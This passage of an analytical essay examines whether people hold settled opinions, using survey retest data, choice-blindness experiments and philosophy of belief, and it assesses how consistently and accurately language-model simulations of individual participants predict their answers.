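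Keswani and colleagues argue that the inconsistency was more than random noise, because it was greater when people found a pair difficult or considered more features. But noise would produce much the same pattern, since it is most likely to change a choice when the decision is close. The timing of the changes is better evidence that some people's standards shifted. The researchers trained a separate statistical model on each person's choices in each session, and the further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. If people had only varied at random around fixed standards, the time between sessions should have made no difference. However, the trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

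Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. For each person, the researchers trained a model on most of their choices and tested it on the rest. Models of people who were inconsistent both in their answers and in the weights they seemed to use had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of people who were consistent in both. For the inconsistent group, models trained on one session also tended to make more errors the later the choices were made.

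People who gave consistent answers to the repeated pairs changed in a different way. As the sessions went on, they relied more on the feature that mattered most to them and less on the others. Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have become tired and stopped considering every feature, in which case their early choices are a better guide to what they would want after careful thought. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by making the choices, in which case their later choices are a better guide.

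## Simulations that answer the same way every time

Researchers can retest a simulation by giving the model the same material and questions again. Park and colleagues did this for simulations of 200 participants, in two independent runs with identical settings. On the General Social Survey, the simulations built from interviews and surveys repeated 95 percent of their answers. The 200 people themselves repeated 80 percent of theirs when asked again two weeks later.

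The table adds two other tasks. Its last column compares the simulations with the first answers of all 1,052 participants.

| Task and measure | Simulation, two runs | Participants, two rounds | Simulation and participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, same answer | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| Big Five statements, same rating | 91% | 58% | 47% |
| Money games, correlation across people | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

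The simulations repeated most of their mistakes too. About 27 percent of the survey predictions were wrong, but only 5 percent of all predictions changed between runs, so at least four-fifths of the wrong ones stayed the same.

The correlation across people between two runs on survey questions was 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the type of simulation, well above the participants' own retest correlations.

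Those simulations used Claude Opus 5.5, but not every model is as consistent. GPT-4o simulations of 100 participants repeated 79 percent of their answers, slightly less than the 81 percent that the participants themselves repeated. The GPT-4o prompt also asked for written reasoning about every option before the answer, which may have added random variation. Whether the model or the prompt explains the difference, a simulation's consistency depends heavily on the software, regardless of whom it represents.

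Opus 5.5 also predicted participants' answers better than GPT-4o did, and some of that advantage may come from giving answers that vary less between runs. On questions with ordered options, interview simulations correlated with participants' answers at 0.51 using GPT-4o and 0.57 using Opus 5.5. After Spearman's correction for noise in both the predictions and the participants' answers, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.66. GPT-4o may therefore have extracted about as much information on how people differ, but random variation in its output hid some of it. If so, averaging several GPT-4o runs would remove part of the difference.

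### Why the answers hardly change

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a step called decoding then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent and "no" 30 percent. At a temperature of 1, the program picks yes 70 percent of the time, and two runs agree 58 percent of the time. At 0.5, it picks yes 84 percent of the time, and two runs agree 74 percent of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, it picks yes every time. The model's original probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the repeated answer at low temperature doesn't mean the evidence for yes is stronger.

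The instructions also encourage the model to give the same answer every time. Park and colleagues ask it to predict a participant's answer, and if the participant says yes 70 percent of the time, the best prediction each time is yes.

Simulations don't reliably reproduce people's tendency to match probabilities, either. Zhang and Ma had six models simulate individual participants on a problem from Twin-2K-500 that tests for this tendency. All six models chose the option with the best chance of being right, but only 30 percent of the participants did.

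Even a prompt with no information about anyone produces consistent answers. Park and colleagues ran such a prompt 200 times and called the result an empty persona. On 83 percent of the questions, all 200 runs gave the same answer. On average, 98 percent of the runs gave the most common answer to a question, so two runs would agree at least 96 percent of the time (0.98²). Two simulations of a real woman, built from her two-hour interview, agree about as often. Since a simulation can be consistent without any information about her opinions, its consistency is no evidence that she has a settled opinion.

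The empty persona's answers are the model's defaults. Simulations built from demographics alone gave the default answer 75 percent of the time and matched the participant 61 percent of the time. Simulations given interviews and surveys gave the default 64 percent of the time and matched the participant 73 percent of the time. When these simulations departed from the default, they matched the participant 67 percent of the time, so the personal information usually changed answers for the better. But rerunning a simulation doesn't reveal whether an answer came from the transcript or the default, since the simulation is likely to repeat either kind.

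The defaults influenced two of the money games particularly strongly. The empty persona sent half of its money in the trust game and paid half into the common pot in the public goods game. Participants sent 68 percent and paid in 74 percent on average, but every type of simulation averaged between 51 and 61 percent in both games. This helps explain why the simulations' choices in the games were so repeatable but so weakly related to what participants did.

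### Steady answers from profile cards

Park and colleagues simulated individuals from detailed information, while Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used much less. They gave 37 models profile cards of Lithuanian employees, with fields such as gender, role and education, and had the models fill in work questionnaires that 263 employees had completed in 2020. Each card describes a real respondent, but two employees with the same details would have identical prompts, so these are closer to simulations of demographic types than of individuals.

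Changing the language of the questionnaire made little difference to the simulated answers. Answers to the Lithuanian and English versions differed by an average of 0.26 points per question on the rating scale, and their correlation was 0.889. The employees answered only in Lithuanian, so nobody knows whether their own answers would have changed as little.

Steady answers can make poor data look good. Psychologists often check a questionnaire by measuring its internal consistency, which is high if people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with related ones. Careless or noisy answers lower it. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of internal consistency, was 0.84 for Park and colleagues' participants on the Big Five statements and between 0.90 and 0.92 for simulations built from interviews or surveys. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to less noise in the simulated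 answers.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that such coherent answers make a questionnaire seem more reliable than human data would justify. They also trained statistical models on the simulated answers and tested them on real employees. The relationships among the simulated answers didn't carry over to people. On average, the models predicted worse than guessing the employees' mean, with an R² of −0.14, compared with 0.28 for the human benchmark.

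AI bots that never change their answers could also make people look more consistent than they are in online surveys. If a fifth of Jenke and King's respondents had been such bots, the real people would have had to change about 29 percent of their answers to produce the observed average of 23 percent. Jenke and King report evidence that severe contamination by bots is unlikely.

### Predicting the chance of each answer

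A simulation can instead give a probability for each possible answer. Accuracy is a poor way to score these forecasts because it counts only whether the answer rated most likely was right. If a woman says yes 70 percent of the time, forecasts of 51 percent and 99 percent for yes both predict "yes", so both are right 70 percent of the time.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A forecaster who is certain the woman will say yes has an error of 0 when she does and 1 when she doesn't, for an expected score of 0.30. A forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09 when she says yes and 0.49 when she says no. Its expected score is

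0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Lower scores are better, so the forecast of 0.7 beats certainty. In general, if she says yes with probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is zero when the forecast equals her true probability. The second part comes from variation in her own answers, so no forecast of her answer probabilities can remove it.

Having the simulation imitate her by answering yes in a random 70 percent of runs would make its predictions worse. Its accuracy would fall from 70 to 58 percent, and its expected Brier score would rise to 0.42, because its random choices would be unrelated to hers. Imitating her inconsistency is useful for showing how varied her answers might be, but reporting the probability is better for predicting any one of them.

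Park and colleagues tested probability forecasts for 200 participants by asking the model how likely each answer option was. The forecasts were well calibrated, so participants chose options given a 70 percent chance, for example, about 70 percent of the time. The calibration error was 0.0014 for simulations built from interviews and surveys. If this is the average squared gap between stated and actual frequencies, as in the standard calculation, the typical gap was under 4 percentage points.

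Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. If 60 percent of people favour a policy, a forecast of 60 percent for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between individuals. Demographic simulations had the smallest calibration error in the test, at 0.0001, but their Brier score was only 3 percent better than if everyone had been given the sample's distribution of answers as their forecast. Simulations built from interviews did 21 percent better than that forecast, and those that also used surveys did 28 percent better.

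The kind of simulation that repeats nearly all of its answers can therefore still give sensible probabilities when the prompt asks for them. Researchers who ask only for a single answer lose this information, because a repeated "yes" looks the same whether the model would have given it a probability of 55 or 95 percent.

### Are consistent answers easier to predict?

Simulations tend to be more accurate where people are more consistent. On the one-third of survey questions where opinions had been most stable over the years, Park and colleagues' participants repeated 81.7 percent of their answers, and the combined simulations matched 74.7 percent. On the least stable third, the figures were 74.6 and 68.8 percent. The middle third fits the pattern less well. Participants repeated 77.4 percent of their answers, but the simulations matched 67.5 percent, slightly less than on the least stable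 third.

The simulations were also least accurate for participants who hadn't finished high school and those with household incomes below $10,000, the two groups that changed their answers most over the two weeks.

The published averages for two-option questions allow a rough estimate for individual answers. When someone changes her answer the second time she is asked, a simulation that makes the same prediction both times must match exactly one of her two answers. If nothing about her has changed, it is equally likely to match the first or the second. Simulations should therefore correctly predict about half of the first answers that people later changed.

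Participants changed their answers to 11.6 percent of these questions, and the combined simulations were wrong about 16.2 percent of first answers. If the simulations were wrong on half of the questions where people changed their answers, those questions account for 5.8 percentage points of the errors. The other 10.4 points, nearly two-thirds of the total, would come from answers that people repeated, and the simulations would have matched 88 percent of those repeated answers.

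That difference can arise even if the simulations had no better information about the answers people repeated. The woman in the earlier example says yes 70 percent of the time. When she gives the same answer twice, a simulation that always predicts yes is right 84 percent of the time (0.49 out of 0.58). When she switches, it is right half the time. The simulation has the same information about her in both cases, and its accuracy differs because the researchers sorted her answers after seeing them.

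### Testing forecasts of inconsistency

If a forecast gives a 70 percent chance that a woman will say yes, she may say yes seven times out of ten, or she may always give the same answer, which is 70 percent likely to be yes given the available information. The expected Brier score for a single answer is 0.21 in both cases. Learning more about her opinions wouldn't improve the forecast in the first case, but one more fact could make it certain in the second.

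Calibration can't separate these possibilities either. Suppose the model forecasts a 70 percent chance of a yes from each of 100 women. About 70 yes answers would support the forecast, whether each woman says yes 70 percent of the time or 70 women always say yes and 30 always say no. Asking them again would separate the two cases, because women who waver would repeat about 58 percent of their answers and the others would repeat all of them.

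Two rounds are also enough to estimate the lowest possible average Brier score for a group. As with film ratings, the limit is half the average squared difference between a person's two answers. For two-option questions, that is half the share of answers that change. Park and colleagues' participants changed 11.6 percent of their answers, so the estimated limit is 0.058. If participants remembered their first answers, the true limit is higher.

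This limit affects how good a 28 percent improvement is. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided and 20 percent of people switch answers, forecasting 50 percent for everyone has a Brier score of 0.25. The best possible forecasts average 0.10, which is a 60 percent improvement. On that question, a 28 percent improvement would be almost half of the maximum. The limit for Park and colleagues' questions depends on the actual mix of answers and options.

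The group average doesn't show which people waver, and two answers from one person help little. A woman who says yes 70 percent of the time has a 49 percent chance of saying yes twice, and one who says yes 90 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance. Asking each woman ten times would distinguish them much better if the answers were independent, since the first would have a 15 percent chance of saying yes at least nine times and the second a 74 percent chance.

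Repeated answers have also helped researchers evaluate programs that classify things people disagree about, such as whether an online comment is toxic. In 2021, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues used repeated labels from the same people to estimate how often they contradicted themselves. This let the researchers separate disagreement between people from noise in each person's labels, and estimate the labels each person would usually give. A person's usual label is a fairer target for a single prediction than one noisy answer, but a method that removes inconsistency as noise doesn't test whether a simulation can predict that inconsistency.

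Testing that would require a forecast for each person on each question, followed by several rounds of answers. Four rounds can be enough to describe a group, but checking individual forecasts takes more rounds, or many people with similar forecasts. The forecasts should also be more accurate than a baseline that gives everyone the question's average rate of switching. Otherwise the model may have identified only which questions are difficult, not who finds them difficult.

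The kidney studies come close to providing such data, with up to ten sessions per person. But some participants' standards seemed to shift between sessions, so a forecast that was accurate at first could be wrong by the tenth session.

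## What inconsistency shows about whether there is an answer

Whether a person repeats her answer isn't enough to show whether she had an opinion, because she may change her answer despite having a settled opinion, or repeat one she made up the first time. Retests and simulations can still provide evidence about whether people have an answer, but only with further assumptions, some of which are false.

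### From inconsistency to no answer

The simplest argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A person with a settled answer to a question gives that answer every time.
- This woman gave two different answers, although nothing relevant had changed.
- Therefore she had no settled answer.

The conclusion follows, but the first premise is false, because people are also inconsistent when they plainly know the answer. Researchers often check whether respondents are paying attention by asking, for example, what colour a red pen writes, or by telling them to select a particular option. Jenke and King included three such checks at both the start and the end of a survey, and the responses weren't measurably more consistent than answers to ordinary questions. Anyone who reads these checks can get them right, so the inconsistency almost certainly came from people who hadn't read them properly.

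Distraction can also make people's answers to ordinary questions less consistent. People who said their minds had wandered while they compared two candidates changed their choice about 31 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for people who had thought only about the question. Some of the distracted people may have been bored because they had no opinion, but people don't lose the opinions they already have when their minds wander.

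A more defensible premise is that a person with a settled answer gives it almost every time, so a changed answer is evidence against a settled one but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a third of people have a settled answer to a yes-or-no question and pick the wrong option 5 percent of the time, a third lean one way and give that answer 80 percent of the time, and a third have no leaning and answer at random. If they are asked twice, their chances of giving two different answers are 9.5, 32 and 50 percent. Among the people whose answers differ, about 10 percent have a settled answer, 35 percent lean one way and 55 percent have no leaning. One change makes it unlikely that the woman has a settled answer, but it is poor evidence that she has no leaning.

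Jenke and King deny that people who change their answers usually lack a preference. However, their model can't show that a preference exists, because it assumes one. They define a preference as a fixed but unobserved state that indicates which of two options is better for the respondent. This state always favours one option, so by their definition nobody can find both equally good or lack a preference. The definition also covers matters a person has never thought about. One of two candidates for a town council may well be better for a woman who has never heard of either, but few people would say she already prefers that candidate.

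The model would make the same predictions if people had no fixed preference. Two women might each choose candidate A three times out of four. One has believed for years that A is 75 percent likely to be the better candidate, and she matches her choices to that probability. The other has no view, so each time she picks one fact at random from the table of attributes and chooses the candidate it favours, and three-quarters of the facts favour A. Repeating the question will never reveal which woman has the fixed belief, as Jenke and King acknowledge.

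They also offer two arguments that don't depend on the model. If people had no real preferences, survey researchers could hardly have replicated so many findings over 75 years, and politicians and advertisers would find it easier to change people's minds. General leanings could explain the replicated findings, though, even if people had no settled answer to most individual questions. The difficulty of changing people's minds is better evidence, but it mainly shows that people resist other people's arguments, and they can be much less resistant to a view they believe is their own.

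### From consistency to an answer

Giving the same answer twice doesn't prove that a woman had that answer before anyone asked. She might remember what she said the first time. An arbitrary starting point can also produce consistent answers, as it did for the students whose prices for an unpleasant sound depended on the first offer they considered. And someone who habitually agrees with nearly every statement in a questionnaire will give much the same answers on a retest, but she would also agree with the opposite statements.

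Someone who can explain and defend an answer may still not have a settled one. In experiments on choice blindness, people defend choices they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at once, and no more than 26 percent even when every later claim of suspicion was counted.

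The reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might praise the dark hair of the woman swapped in for her. Others described the face they had really chosen, so some trace of the original choice remained.

People may not care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. One statement was that the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a hidden paper slip came away, replacing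 some statements with their opposites but leaving the ratings unchanged. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

Participants corrected fewer than half of the reversed answers, and 69 percent accepted at least one. Three independent judges read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings, and agreed that 53 percent of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their earlier view. Many of the original answers had been far from neutral. Missed reversals had moved answers by 4.4 points on average, and participants missed nearly a third of the reversals of ratings at either end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals.

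A fluent and apparently sincere defence is therefore weak evidence that someone held the opinion beforehand. But the experiment doesn't show that participants had no opinion. They were looking at their own ratings on paper, and most people have good reason to trust a written record over their memory. If the researchers had asked the question again without showing the ratings, many participants might have returned to their original answer. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that an attitude is real only if its owner notices the reversal, which would imply that half of Swedes have no clear attitudes about the most prominent moral issues in their country.

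Other experiments suggest that something of the original opinion survives. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. The participants also kept their voting intentions. Swedish participants were more malleable in an earlier study, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013). They detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and some then changed how they meant to vote. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2012) concedes that some preferences, such as the preference against a death sentence, are too firm for any psychological trick to change.

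A choice that someone only believes she made can affect what she chooses later. In Johansson, Hall and colleagues' *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), participants chose between the same pairs of faces again. They were more likely to choose a face they had originally rejected if the card trick had led them to think they had chosen it. Someone who then kept choosing that face would look consistent, although her preference began with the trick.

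Older experiments on how choices affect preferences are harder to interpret. In a typical one, a woman gives Athens and Paris the same rating as holiday destinations, chooses Athens, and afterwards rates it higher than Paris. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* discusses the objection that such experiments are fundamentally flawed, because she may have liked Athens slightly more from the start and the first ratings were too crude to detect it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Current Decisions Shape Your Future Preferences*, a later study avoided this problem by having participants choose without knowing what the options were. They still came to think better of what they had chosen. A blind choice can't reveal an existing preference, so the act of choosing must have produced the change.

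### From predictability to an answer

A simulation that beats the most-common-answer baseline shows that facts about a person affect how she answers. Park and colleagues' combined simulations beat it by 13.5 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily show that her answers already existed and that the model found them.

In some cases it did find them. Participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions in their interviews, and the answer to about another four in ten could be inferred from what they said. For roughly half of the questions, the transcripts contain neither a stated answer nor a basis for inferring one. Even when participants stated an answer, they could have formed that opinion during the interview that morning, shortly before the survey.

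Park and colleagues also tested the simulations with 80 percent of each interview transcript randomly removed. Accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so the simulations kept about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing the most common answer. If that advantage came mainly from separate statements of opinion on each subject, it should have fallen much further. Much of it probably comes from general facts that come up repeatedly, such as how religious someone is.

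General facts about a person can make their answer predictable before they have one. Suppose a town proposes a new tax that none of its residents has ever considered. Half are Democrats, who support the tax 80 percent of the time when asked, and half are Republicans, who support it 20 percent of the time. A simulation that predicts each resident's answer from their party will be right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a guess that ignores party. It predicts the opinion each resident is likely to construct when asked, rather than one they already remember.

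A constructed answer can still be determinate. A competent adult asked to multiply 17 by 24 probably has no answer stored in her memory, but her knowledge of arithmetic ensures that she will arrive at 408. The vegetarian who refuses an unfamiliar sausage is similar. Whether a person retrieves an answer or works it out, it is determinate if facts about her guarantee it, rather than only making it likely and leaving the rest to the question's wording, her mood or the order of her thoughts.

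Very high accuracy could be evidence of such a guarantee. If a simulation correctly predicts 98 out of 100 people's answers to a yes-or-no question, no more than about four of them can have answered as if tossing a coin, since the simulation would be wrong about half of those people. The combined simulations matched 83.8 percent of answers to two-option questions, so up to 32 percent of those answers could have been coin tosses. The participants' retest agreement lowers that limit to about 23 percent, provided that memory of their first answers didn't raise the agreement.

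The current accuracy of simulations supports the claim that people have dispositions, meaning tendencies that make some answers more likely than others, but it doesn't show that most of their answers were determinate. Even 98 percent accuracy would show this only for the wording and circumstances tested. With the bets that produce preference reversals, for example, a woman's choice between the bets and the price she puts on each might be determinate, but there might be no fact about which bet she prefers overall.

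### Cases that nobody has put to her

Park and colleagues' participants repeated about 80 percent of their answers, but this does not show that they also have answers to about 80 percent of the questions they have never considered. The second round repeated every measure except the interview, so by then participants had considered every question at least once. They had also spent two hours discussing their lives and opinions. If a question led someone to form an answer in the first round, the retest measured how well that answer lasted. Any retest has this limit, because asking a question the first time makes the person consider it.

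When a person has never considered a question, her answer might depend on the day it first comes up or the conversation before it. She can only encounter it for the first time once, so researchers have to compare groups. Suppose 60 percent of people say yes to a new proposal after reading one fair introduction, and 45 percent of a similar group say yes after reading another. If chance doesn't explain the difference, at least 15 percent of people would answer differently depending on the introduction.

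The true share of people whose answer depends on the introduction could be as high as 95 percent. This would happen if 55 percent would say yes after the first introduction and no after the second, 40 percent would do the reverse, and 5 percent would say yes either way. Equal results in the two groups would not prove that individual answers are stable either, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

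Each run of a simulation starts without any memory of the last, so researchers could ask it about a new treatment under a hundred different introductions and count how often the answer changed. But this would show how sensitive the model is to the introduction, and nobody can run the same experiment on the person it represents, who would remember being asked before. *Identity from the Outside* argues that a good copy should match the range of responses a person might give in a situation, given their history, rather than the one response they do give. It also acknowledges that nobody can observe this range directly, so researchers have to estimate it from a few repetitions and a statistical model, whose assumptions affect the result.

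Few people have had to divide $5 with an anonymous stranger, so the money games come closer to an unconsidered case than most of the survey questions do. The simulations' poor results in the games are a reason to doubt that success on familiar questions will carry over to unfamiliar choices. They aren't evidence that the participants' choices were indeterminate, because the researchers may have lacked the right information. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal how people see themselves and what values they profess without showing how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. The models they fine-tuned on other participants' choices had smaller errors, but only because they predicted nearly the same choice for everyone.

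The participants' consistency in the games is also ambiguous. They may have repeated their choices because they are reliably generous or selfish, or because they remembered what they did the first time. Researchers could reduce the role of memory by using a different unfamiliar task in each round. For example, participants might divide money in the first round and, two weeks later, decide how long to help a stranger with a tedious job. If those who gave more money also gave more time, something about them would have carried over to a case they had not considered. Medical decisions would still differ from these tasks. In most of the games, a participant has to guess what a stranger will do, but her wishes about her own treatment don't depend on such a guess.

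### Four conditions compared

The table compares four conditions a woman might be in when she faces a yes-or-no question. She may have a settled answer, a noisy leaning (she usually gives one answer but sometimes the other), reasons on both sides that balance exactly, or no view until someone asks.

| Condition | Repeated askings | Changed wording | More reflection | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
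| Settled answer | Same answer, apart from slips | Same answer if the meaning is the same | Same answer, with fewer slips | Could approach 100% |
| Noisy leaning | One answer more often than the other | Changes the odds, and sometimes the usual answer | Probably makes the usual answer more frequent | At best, the frequency of her usual answer |
| Even balance | Each answer about half the time | A slightly better offer on one side decides it | Stays balanced unless she thinks of a new reason | About 50%, however much the model knows |
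| Nothing until asked | Repeats the first answer if she remembers it, otherwise may vary | The first wording may decide the answer | May produce an answer, which may depend on where she starts | From 50% to nearly 100%, depending on how predictably she forms an answer |

Asking a woman the same question repeatedly can't, on its own, show whether she had a settled answer or made one up and remembered it. Changing the wording later may not help either, if she recognises the question and wants to be consistent. Researchers can learn more by comparing groups who each see a different version of the question for the first time. This shows how the version affects a group's answers, but not which people it affects.

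Low simulation accuracy is the weakest evidence about whether the woman has an answer. A score of 50 percent could mean that she is evenly balanced, that she has no view, or that the model failed to predict a firm opinion. High accuracy rules out an even balance, but she may still have had no answer until she was asked and then formed one predictably.

Making one option slightly better can help show whether two options are evenly balanced. Suppose a woman can't decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. If she considers the two exactly equal, one extra month of life for the first patient should settle the matter. In hard choices, a small improvement like this often doesn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang has used such cases to argue that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. If Chang is right, someone can consider a choice thoroughly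 and have plenty of reasons on both sides without any answer following from them. Jenke and King's definition of a preference excludes this possibility.

### Patterns and in-between beliefs

The table assumes that a person is always definitely in one condition or another. Some philosophers deny that beliefs and desires are so clear-cut.

Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and *Real Patterns* (1991) that a person has a belief or desire if others can reliably predict their behaviour by assuming that they have it and are broadly rational. The pattern in their behaviour can be real without being perfect, just as a picture remains recognisable under random specks. On this view, having an opinion consists in being predictable in this way, so successful prediction is more than a clue to something hidden in the person's head.

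This strengthens the argument from predictability but changes its conclusion. The evidence for the pattern comes from many answers and actions, any one of which can be an exception. A woman could really lean left on economic questions even if nothing about her determines what she thinks about who should own the power stations.

Dennett also held that two people can see different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is correct. Suppose two simulations of a woman are equally accurate on everything she has said or done, but disagree about whether she would accept a new treatment. If everything she is disposed to do also fits both equally well, neither is the uniquely correct account of what she wants. Critics object that the causes of behaviour matter as well as the pattern, since a skilled impersonator could give all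 of a woman's answers without sharing any of her opinions.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) describes another way a question about someone's beliefs can lack a simple answer. It treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions to say, do, think and feel certain things, and someone can have only part of the cluster. For example, a man who is gradually forgetting an old acquaintance's surname may be unable to recall it but still recognise it in a list. At some point it is not quite right to say either that he believes this is her surname or that he doesn't.

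A woman might tell her friends that there is nothing wrong with sex before marriage, yet feel disappointed when her son moves in with his girlfriend. Even someone who knew both things would have no simple answer to whether she thinks it is wrong. She needn't be unsure or feel torn, because different situations bring out different parts of her attitude.

If she then gives two different answers on a survey, each may express something true about her. Her lack of a settled answer therefore doesn't show that she had nothing to report, which is the inference made in the argument from inconsistency. Narrower questions, such as what she would say to a friend or how she would react to her son's news, could still have definite answers. A simulation might predict those very well, even though the general question has no single correct answer.

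An in-between attitude should also produce a different pattern of inconsistency than noise would. If different situations bring out different dispositions in the woman, she should give one answer fairly reliably after thinking about her friends and another after thinking about her son. If the variation is noise, her answers should vary as much within each situation as between them.

### What she would want after reflection

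Some philosophers would say that quick answers to surveys are the wrong thing to predict. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what she would want herself to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. On a similar view of wishes, a woman could be very inconsistent in surveys and still have a definite wish, the one she would reach after careful reflection. A simulation could, on that view, predict all of her survey answers and still be wrong about what she wants. The wish she would reach on reflection also seems closer to what matters when a family has to decide for her.

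Different ways of reflecting must lead to the same result for there to be only one such wish. David Sobel argued in 1994 that they may not. Someone who learns about several possible lives by experiencing them one after another may judge the later ones differently because of the earlier ones. Similarly, a woman might refuse a treatment if she hears about its side effects before its benefits, but accept it if she hears about the benefits first. Unless one order is the right one, she would have two reflective wishes, and there would be no fact about which is correct.

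Evidence on whether deliberation makes people's answers more consistent is mixed, and most of it covers deliberation lasting seconds or minutes. Jenke and King found that respondents' inconsistency fell steeply over the first ten seconds and then levelled off. In the first choice-blindness experiment, people with unlimited time noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds. But even when the faces looked quite different, people with unlimited time immediately noticed no more than 27 percent of the swaps.

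Spending longer on the moral survey did not change how many reversals people noticed, but politically active participants noticed more reversals when the statements concerned current issues than when they concerned general principles. Long involvement with a particular issue may do more to settle an opinion than a few extra minutes on a questionnaire.

Thinking harder can also change a choice without improving it. In a 1993 experiment, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked some students to analyse why they liked or disliked each of a set of posters, then let all the students choose one to take home. The students who had analysed their reasons tended to choose different posters from the rest and were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. They may have given too much weight to the reasons that were easiest to put into words.

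None of these studies followed people through several days of informed thought about a serious decision. A study that did could randomly vary the order in which people learn the relevant facts, then ask for their answers immediately and again a week later. If the groups gave different answers at first but similar ones at the end, this would suggest that reflection had reduced the influence of the order. It still wouldn't prove that each person would have reached the same answer with either order, because individual differences could cancel out across the group.

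Accurate simulations could help with this problem. Suppose a simulation predicts each person's final yes-or-no answer before the study begins, without knowing which order that person will get, and is correct for 95 percent of people in each group. If a person's answer depends on the order, the prediction must be wrong under one of the two orders. The share of such people therefore can't exceed 10 percent, the sum of the two groups' error rates. At 84 percent accuracy, about what the combined simulations achieve on two-option survey questions, the limit would be 32 percent.
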